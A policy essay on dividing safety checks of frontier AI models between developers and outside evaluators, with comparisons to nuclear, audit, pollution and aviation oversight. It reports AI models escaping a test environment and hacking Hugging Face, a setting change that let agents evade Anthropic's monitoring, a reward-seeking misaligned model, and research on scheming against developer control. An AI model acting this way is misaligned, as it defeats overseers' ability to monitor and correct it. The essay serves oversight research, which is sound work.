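Drawing out a model's abilities takes the most effort to repeat. An evaluator that reads a report of failed attempts can judge whether they were reasonable, but it can't tell what a better attempt would have achieved. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods to test the developer's conclusions. Because the two parties' errors tend to overlap, a small test using the evaluator's own methods can add more assurance than a large repetition of the developer's tests.

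Making the evidence checkable also adds work for the developer, which has to save every transcript, set up the secure hardware and answer reviewers' questions. This is probably much less work than the evaluator saves on an automated test with thousands of tasks, but the two amounts may be closer for a single experiment that the developer has to explain at length.

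## How do present laws and agreements divide the work?

In Kattwinkel and Preusser's contract, the agent looks for proof first, the principal searches only if the agent has none, and the agent earns more when it finds the proof itself. Present laws and agreements on frontier models mostly share the first of these features, since developers test their own models before anyone else does. They differ in what brings in a second party, who pays that party and who decides what it can publish.

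### Documents first, tests if they fall short

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the theorem's sequential checking. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models) to evaluate the model and document the tests. Under Article 91, the European Commission can request those documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

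The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Complete documents therefore make an evaluation less likely but don't rule it out.

The Act doesn't oblige the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents fall short, so developers can't be sure that it will. The Act also gives developers little in return for good evidence. They don't need approval before release, so submitting thorough documents doesn't let them release sooner. The only benefit is avoiding the work of supporting an evaluation. In the hypothetical virus example, the developer spent 20 person-weeks when it proved its claim alone, but only 3 when the evaluator investigated alone. A developer that cared only about saving effort would therefore submit thin documents and leave the testing to the AI Office.

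The Act tries to prevent this with fines, whereas the theorem uses a bonus. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for neglecting its own tests or for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

Developers can also sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These tests are in addition to the developer's own, so good internal results don't reduce the evaluator's work.

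The code lets a developer go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. This saves effort without much loss of assurance, provided the two models really are alike. The second is when the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. This saves effort but reduces assurance, and the developer has to allow for the added uncertainty.

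### Outside checks in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do all the testing itself as long as it discloses this. A developer that breaks the law, for instance by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

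SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an outside evaluator's work could supply evidence for these reports. This would save the developer effort, the reverse of the saving in the theorem.

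Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and follow a fixed schedule, so a developer with excellent evidence is audited as often as one with poor evidence.

The text that Charnock and colleagues quote requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor can therefore concentrate on whether the developer published an adequate framework and followed it, which takes much less effort than testing a model for dangerous abilities. But such an audit can easily miss a weak test. If a framework commits the developer to a hacking test with a small token budget, the developer complies by running that test, even if a larger budget would have revealed much more. The law also has the developer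 hire the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer.

### Why evaluators began working inside companies

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release couldn't have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every copy in use.

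A finished model may also show no trace of something that was visible during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model can later stop stating such reasoning, and an evaluator that receives only the final version would then have to work much harder to detect it.

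METR carried out the first assessment by an embedded evaluator in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system selected activity to monitor by checking whether it came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent could change one setting to make its activity appear to come from elsewhere and largely escape monitoring. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A remote evaluator would have needed an accurate copy of those systems, which Anthropic would have had to keep up to date.

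Working on site can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Developers have good reason to worry that a similar theft could give attackers access to an unreleased model.

But hosting evaluators takes up the developer's time too. Charnock and colleagues list tasks such as vetting evaluators, providing managed laptops and arranging escorts. They expect the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators because so few organizations can do this work. They recommend a continuous presence, partly to avoid setting up each visit from scratch.

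If each visit takes one evaluator a week to set up and three weeks to carry out, four visits a year take 16 person-weeks and provide 12 weeks of testing. An evaluator who stays for 46 working weeks needs only one week of set-up and provides 45 weeks of testing. Each week of testing then takes 1.02 person-weeks instead of 1.33, but the evaluator's total effort almost triples. A continuous presence therefore provides additional assurance more efficiently, but it would reduce total effort only if it replaced long or frequent visits.

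### What developers promised and what they signed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an external team and give it "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised employee-like access. Anthropic has since announced near-employee access for METR.

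OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second project, on monitoring. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

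These agreements let outsiders do much more than question a finished model. Depending on the project, OpenAI offers earlier versions of models, training data, source code and talks with the researchers responsible. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

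Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised on September 12. He finds it plausible that the agreements meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, as OpenAI says, but points out that the company left out Altman's stronger promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

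OpenAI may therefore have kept only one of the two commitments so far. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment that has broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

Narrower access can make an assessment look efficient. If OpenAI shows Transluce ten of its fifty tests, the review takes fewer hours, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked the other forty. The review saves effort without reducing assurance only if checking those ten reveals as much as checking all fifty would have.

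### Claims that evaluators try to refute

Apollo Research has applied its idea of testing developers' safety claims to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's control.
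2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, somebody would notice.

In the theorem's terms, this design requires the developer to make its claim before the evaluator searches, although the developer has usually done most of its own testing by then. The evaluator also knows what to look for, which should save it some time.

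The third claim shows how much the evaluator still relies on the developer's evidence. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 tasks. An evaluator would need a random sample of about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25,000 hours, or 625 person-weeks.

If the developer's monitoring software has already flagged one transcript in a thousand as suspicious, the evaluator can read the 300 flagged transcripts in 25 hours. The chance of finding an attempt is still 95% if the monitoring flags every attempt, but it drops to 78% if the monitoring misses half of them. The evaluator therefore has to test the monitoring before relying on the flags, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

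A developer may need outside help to judge how good its own tests are. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model that Anthropic's automated alignment tests failed to identify as severely misaligned, even though it was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could run a test suite on models with known faults, like this one, to estimate directly how often the suite misses them. This would probably take less work than building a second suite, and would help the evaluator decide where one is needed.

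Evaluators could also write tests for the developer to run on unfinished versions of its model. Charnock and colleagues suggest this as an early step, since the tests can run during training without delaying a release. Each party would do what it finds easier, because the evaluator has a fresh view of what could go wrong and the developer has the models and computers. The evaluator would then need proof that the developer ran the tests as written, which an attested evaluation could provide.

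An evaluator who starts from the developer's claims may look only where the developer points. METR's first project at OpenAI gives the evaluator more freedom. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within agreed limits. A developer's list of claims can't replace this work, because neither party knows in advance which claims are missing from it.

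### Who pays, and on what conditions

Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for projects that include risk assessments and investigations of incidents. When someone else pays the evaluators, their work costs the developer less, but their hours still count toward the total effort.

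A letter from a group that sets standards for outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has over 100 signatories. They want evaluators to have:

- independence from the developer, including editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings
- colleagues from several organizations with different expertise and views
- freedom to explain their methods, findings and terms of access
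- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work

Read literally, the ban on pay that depends on findings rules out Zou's contract, which pays an expert only for proof. It may also rule out the vigilant pay that Bova et al. propose, which an evaluator must return if it misses an unsafe developer. The Forum wants evaluators to be independent of AI companies, and a government that paid for proof of danger would bias them towards finding danger, which is less worrying than a bias towards the companies. A fixed fee avoids a financial bias either way but gives the evaluator no financial reason to keep looking.

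Using several external organizations also increases total effort unless they divide the subjects among themselves. OpenAI's four evaluators have mostly different tasks, so they broaden the checking more than they repeat it. However, when only one organization checks a subject, nobody else outside the company can notice that organization's mistakes.

Goodfire's role is the hardest to reconcile with the Forum's conditions. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This work may well make models safer, and it may reduce OpenAI's own effort, but a regulator should probably count it as part of the developer's verification, not as an independent second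 check.

### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. This is common practice for security flaws, since an early report could help attackers.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if a removal seriously affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

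The ban covers publishing results about internal models, the kind that prompted the move to embedded evaluators. The committee can still act on what it reads, but outsiders will have to trust that it does.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), has an unusual rule for what OpenAI employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

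This works like a small version of sequential checking. Apollo has to find its own proof only if OpenAI refuses to confirm the information. OpenAI has some reason to confirm what is true, because readers may draw their own conclusions from a refusal. But it has less reason to confirm damaging information, so Apollo has to do the most work to publish it.

Amodei proposed narrower limits for Anthropic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company could remove information that is sensitive for commercial or security reasons, legally privileged or confidential to others, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. They recommend similar limits, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. More developers might then agree to take part.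 Readers could reasonably suspect bad news whenever an assessment produced no report, though a developer might also block one to protect a real secret.

Inviting external evaluators also carries a legal risk, because it may create documents that later appear in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Voluntary agreements therefore put developers that invite evaluators at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of this disadvantage.

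### Does any arrangement reward the developer's own proof?

The table compares the main arrangements. "Developer" under publication means that the developer writes what the public reads.

| Arrangement | First check | What triggers an outside check | Does it matter who supplied the evidence? | Who pays the outsider | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk | A little, since good documents can avert an evaluation | The Commission | The Commission, bound by confidentiality |
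| EU code of practice | Developer | A new model, with two exceptions | No | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer |
| California and New York | Developer | Nothing in the law | No | The developer, if it hires one | Developer |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Each new year | No | Usually the developer, which retains the auditor | Developer, for its framework |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | Developer | The agreement | No | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal models |
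| GovAI's proposal | Developer | Continuous, with extra investigations after incidents | No | Open, but not according to findings | Evaluator, with narrow redactions |

Charnock and colleagues, in recommendations from the research organization GovAI, want the developer to name a senior employee who must respond to the evaluator's findings, and serious problems to go to the board and eventually to a government body. This would give the findings more weight, but the developer would still gain nothing extra by finding a problem or proving a claim before the evaluator does.

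A more basic problem with the voluntary agreements is that OpenAI sets the terms of its own examination. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An evaluator can damage a company's reputation with a critical report, but it can't delay a release or offer a faster one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government with these powers could act as the theorem's principal because it could withhold something valuable. If it could also shorten the wait for a developer that supplied good evidence, it would have a supplier-contingent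 reward. But deciding how much to shorten the wait would be as hard as deciding how much to speed up approval.

### How much work evaluators have done

A few evaluators have published how many people they sent and for how long. The last column is an upper limit on the work done on site, calculated as if everyone worked full time for the whole period.

| Work | People | Time | Person-weeks on site |
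|---|---|---|---|
| METR tests Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident | 3 | 6 days | 3.6 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | About 104 |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Unstated | 6 weeks | Unknown |

The Apollo and Transluce figures are for planned work, and the other two are for completed work. The four figures vary by a factor of about 30, mainly because the tasks differ. METR's evaluator attacked some of one company's monitoring, while Apollo will examine training, testing and internal use.

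Other reviews are harder to convert into hours. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 took a small team about three weeks. Some of this work carried over to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which drew on the answers METR had already received, a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Reusing this evidence probably saved both sides some time. The published token budget for UK AISI's hacking test measures computing, not the time staff spent designing the test or reading the results.

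These figures can't establish that sharing evidence saves effort, because none comes with a figure for the same job done without the developer's evidence. They also leave out the hours OpenAI spends approving staff, preparing transcripts, answering questions and reviewing the draft for secrets, which could offset part of what the evaluator saves.

Outside tests don't necessarily replace internal ones. OpenAI describes the external assessments of GPT-5, which covered subjects including hacking, deception and laboratory planning, as a supplement to its own. If the company still ran every test it would have run without them, the outside work increased the total effort, though the added assurance may have justified it.

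The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident suggests that poor evidence makes evaluators' work take longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand how its agents had used a shared message board to coordinate the attack. The visit was planned for two days. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI invited the team back twice to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of its report. The team had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts, couldn't query the model involved, and handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Better data at the start might have shortened the visit, but the team might instead have used the time saved to investigate further.

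To measure the saving, researchers could give two evaluation teams the same model with hidden faults, but give only one team the developer's test results. They would then compare how many hours each team and its supporting developer staff needed to find the same share of the faults.

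## What happened when other industries split the checking?

Other industries have split their checks for decades, and nuclear inspectors even published the number of working days they saved.

### Two inspectorates in the same nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to build them. In the European Union, a regional body called Euratom inspects the same plants as the IAEA. For years, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work at some plants and joined them in teams at others. By 1991, both organizations had concluded that the IAEA was spending far more inspection time in Euratom's countries than elsewhere.

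*Safeguards in the European Union*, by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes the partnership that replaced these arrangements in 1992. Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that one inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could do a task that had occupied inspectors from both. Quality checks allowed each organization to still reach its own conclusions. The organizations also agreed to share laboratory work. In 1990, the IAEA had taken more than 300 samples and Euratom had probably taken at least as many, though half the combined number would have been enough. Cameras and measuring equipment replaced some visits.

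The table shows the IAEA's inspection effort in person-days per year, so three inspectors on site for one day count as three.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All the countries covered | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |
| Plutonium–uranium fuel plant A | 650 | 330 |
| Plutonium–uranium fuel plant B | 410 | 290 |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |

The total fell by 60%, but partly because two large plants closed, and plant A wasn't fully operating. At plant B and the German plant, the combined effort fell by 59%, from 860 days to 355, so the new arrangements probably saved a lot of effort even without the closures. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, gives a smaller reduction of nearly 25%, but counts inspections instead of days. The IAEA also began sending fewer inspectors on some visits, which saves days without reducing the number of inspections.

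These figures leave out Euratom's working days, so they don't measure how much the two organizations saved together. Sharing laboratories should have reduced the work of both, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected plant operators to spend less time on inspections too. The IAEA saved so much because it had been repeating work that Euratom was already doing. An evaluator that has never repeated a developer's tests can't save effort this way.

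### Could the IAEA still reach its own conclusions?

Governments argued about Euratom's independence long before the partnership. According to ODI, a British think tank, critics objected when European countries set it up in the 1950s that it would be inspecting itself. In the late 1960s, according to Fischer, the Soviet Union was anxious about West Germany's nuclear potential and blocked attempts to keep Euratom as the only inspector there.

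The IAEA's head, Hans Blix, raised the same issue in 1992. He told the agency's governors that a genuine partnership with Euratom would be acceptable but that delegating the IAEA's tasks to it would not. He said the IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions.

Under the plan for surveillance cameras, Euratom's inspectors could install and remove the sealed cameras, which spared the IAEA some visits. Devices on the cameras recorded where they had been, and the two organizations reviewed the recordings together. The IAEA could therefore use evidence that Euratom had helped collect without just taking Euratom's word. Attested evaluations would give an evaluator of frontier models similar protection.

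The partnership was meant to save effort without changing the level of assurance, since inspectors still had to meet all of the IAEA's criteria. But those criteria mainly covered material that countries had declared. In 1991, the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. More careful measurements at those sites might have revealed nothing about the secret ones. Similarly, a developer and an evaluator can divide a list of tests efficiently and still miss a danger that none of the tests cover.

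*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the American government's audit office, describes the IAEA's attempt to correct this. The agency wanted to look for secret sites and recover the cost by inspecting known ones less. Canada's representative thought the agency should be able to reduce inspections at power reactors once it could give credible assurance that a country had no secret activities. American officials thought it unwise to replace proven inspections with untested methods. An IAEA official pointed out that failing to find traces of secret enrichment doesn't prove that none took place.

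GAO doubted that new technology would save as much as the IAEA hoped. In 1995, the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring at 79 sites could cut inspection effort there by two thirds and save $2.3 million a year. The equipment would cost about $6.25 million to install and $1 million a year to run. If the estimated saving didn't allow for these costs, the equipment would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Inspectors would also have to analyse the recordings, so the IAEA might still need almost as many inspectors, even if they made fewer trips.

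The IAEA later reduced routine inspections in countries where it had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To reach that conclusion, it needs broader information and access than its ordinary agreements provide. A country that grants this access can therefore earn lighter inspections, somewhat as the agent in the theorem is rewarded for its own evidence.

### When company auditors help outside auditors

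Many large companies employ internal auditors to check their accounts and controls. An external auditor then examines the accounts for shareholders. In the United States, external auditors follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the public inspector that Congress created in 2002. One of these standards, AS 2605, allows external auditors to use the internal auditors' work.

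Before relying on internal auditors' work, the external auditor has to assess whether they are competent and objective. Their objectivity depends partly on whom they report to, and the IIA, their professional body, says they must report directly to the organization's governing body. The external auditor must then test some of their work, either by re-examining the same items or by examining similar ones. Where the risk of a serious error is high, or the accounts depend heavily on judgement, the external auditor can't rely on the internal auditors' work alone. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion.

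Researchers have mostly measured the saving by the external auditor's fee. In *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees*, Felix, Gramling and Maletta (2001) compared companies statistically, using factors earlier research had linked to fees. They found that the internal auditors' contribution to the external audit was a significant determinant of the fee, which was lower when they contributed more. In Hong Kong, fees were also lower where companies had larger internal audit departments and where external auditors had unlimited access to the internal auditors' working papers.

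Other studies have found different results. *The Relationship Between Internal Auditing and External Audit Fees* (2017), which examines companies in Kuwait, describes the earlier results as mixed, with some studies finding lower fees, some higher fees and some no significant relationship. *Internal audit and audit fees* looked at 300 of the largest listed companies and found that those with an internal audit function paid more for their external audits, and that this relationship had grown stronger since 2000.

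These findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Suppose a simple company needs 1,000 hours of external auditing and has no internal auditors. A more complicated company needs 1,300 hours of auditing, but its internal auditors do 150 of them, which leaves 1,150 for the external auditor. Comparing the two companies would suggest that internal auditors increase the external auditor's work by 15%, although they reduced it by 150 hours. Felix and colleagues measured how much the internal auditors contributed, which is closer to the question than whether a company has any.

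Even a lower fee doesn't prove that total effort fell. If internal auditors spend 200 hours preparing work that saves the external auditor 150 hours, total effort rises even though the fee falls. Fees also depend on competition and the hourly rate. So these studies can show at most that the external auditor sometimes charges less.

The evidence on quality comes mostly from inspectors who checked whether external auditors had relied on others appropriately. PCAOB (2005) found that some auditors used other people's work less than the rules allowed, and expected them to save time by using it more. A new standard, AS 5, replaced those rules in 2007. The IIA's *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* reports that PCAOB inspectors then found that some auditors missed chances to rely on others for low-risk tests, such as checks of certain system reports. In numerous other cases,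 auditors had reduced their own work too much.

The IAASB (2010), which sets international auditing standards, heard similar complaints. Some people thought its standards made too little use of internal auditors' knowledge, while others thought external auditors relied too much on internal auditors. None of these findings measures how many serious errors got through as a result, but they suggest that auditors find it hard to judge how much to rely on a client's staff, even with detailed rules and long experience.

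### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential have to submit yearly audits. Until a reform in 2015, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already looked strict, since a plant couldn't keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups, one of which kept the old system. The other group's audits changed in four ways over two years:

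- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59% exceeded it. The auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

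The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole improvement.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't test the four changes separately, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-measurement, auditors could keep the higher fee and continue inventing readings. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

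The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly through cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator punished those plants most. It ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

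The reform increased the cost of checking. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements. Under the new system, auditors received 45,000 rupees. If re-measuring costs about as much as measuring, checking a fifth of the readings adds 9,000, for a total of 54,000 per plant. The old audits took less effort because auditors often skipped the work, so they were cheaper but provided less assurance. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform's benefits exceeded its full costs, including new pollution controls, by about $6,000 per plant.

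The accuracy bonus could also motivate evaluators without rewarding a particular finding. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, whether the plants were clean or dirty. Such a bonus may be compatible with the AI Evaluator Forum's wish to keep pay independent of findings, but it requires a second measurement reliable enough to check the first against. Evaluators of frontier models can get one when they grade transcripts, but not when they try to draw out a model's abilities.

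Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the reform. It required random assignment from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require somebody to double-check the auditors' work. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time if the people re-measuring the pollution began to collude with the auditors.

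### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some of a manufacturer's employees check new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen staff. Delegation saved the FAA a great deal of effort. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all such work itself.

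Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. The inquiries found more specific failures in how the FAA and Boeing had divided the work.

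The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had handed over more of the work as certification went on. Early on, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft or its testing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Boeing also changed MCAS after the FAA had begun assessing it. The original version could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and the final version by up to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to assess Boeing's checks independently.

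A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also withheld important evidence. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but Boeing didn't tell the agency.

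These employees also had reasons to stay quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They worked for both Boeing and the regulator, but only Boeing decided their pay and careers.

After the crashes, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the aircraft before letting it fly again, not counting the work of Boeing and foreign regulators. A thorough check of MCAS before certification would probably have taken a small fraction of this time. The FAA had therefore only postponed some of the work it saved earlier, and hundreds of people died because of the delay.

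In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and set penalties for companies that interfere with them. The law also requires the FAA to examine the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating checks of them. Before the law passed, the FAA had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it returned part of this job, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This let the FAA use some of its inspectors' time elsewhere in the factory while still doing enough certifications itself to notice problems.

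### How do frontier evaluations compare?

The table separates the party that checks first from the party that reviews or repeats its work.

| Case | Who chose and paid the first checker? | Did the second checker keep its own capacity? | Could both measure the result exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | European governments, through Euratom | Yes, the IAEA kept its inspectors and criteria | Largely for declared material, but not for secret sites |
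| Financial audit | The company | Yes, though external auditors sometimes used it too little | Often for transactions, less so for estimates |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | No routine re-measurement | Yes, but nobody compared measurements |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers assigned auditors, and a central fund paid them | Yes, colleges re-measured 20% of readings | Yes, for most purposes |
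| 737 MAX | Boeing | Too little to assess MCAS independently | Only in part, since safety depended on how pilots would react |
| Frontier models | The developer | A few evaluators have it, but depend on developers for access | For some automated tests, but not for the absence of a dangerous ability |

Frontier developers choose and pay the staff who run the first tests on their models, as Boeing did. Judging by financial audit, this can be acceptable if an outsider retests enough of the work. But in many frontier evaluations the developer also picks the outsider, much as plants picked their own auditors under Gujarat's old system. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, because there are few evaluators and a new one needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to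 get started.

The second checker's capacity is harder to judge from outside. UK AISI has its own difficult hacking tests, and METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic had missed. But the FAA had capable engineers too, and they still lost track of one important system. An evaluator that mostly reviews documents could likewise lose the knowledge it needs to recognize what is missing. To prevent this, it could regularly run a few complete evaluations itself, even when the developer's evidence looks good.

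Frontier models can also change late in development, much as MCAS did. An evaluator may test an early version before the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. Even an accurate test can then provide little information about the model that the public receives. The developer therefore has to report late changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards.

The clearest difference between the Gujarat audits and frontier AI evaluations is that pollution can be measured exactly. Two laboratories that measure the same waste water should get similar figures, so a discrepancy can reveal a dishonest auditor. When two evaluators test an AI model for a dangerous ability, their agreement or disagreement is harder to interpret. Inspections for secret nuclear sites are a closer comparison, because there too, inspectors can verify what a country declares much more easily than they can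 establish that it has nothing else.
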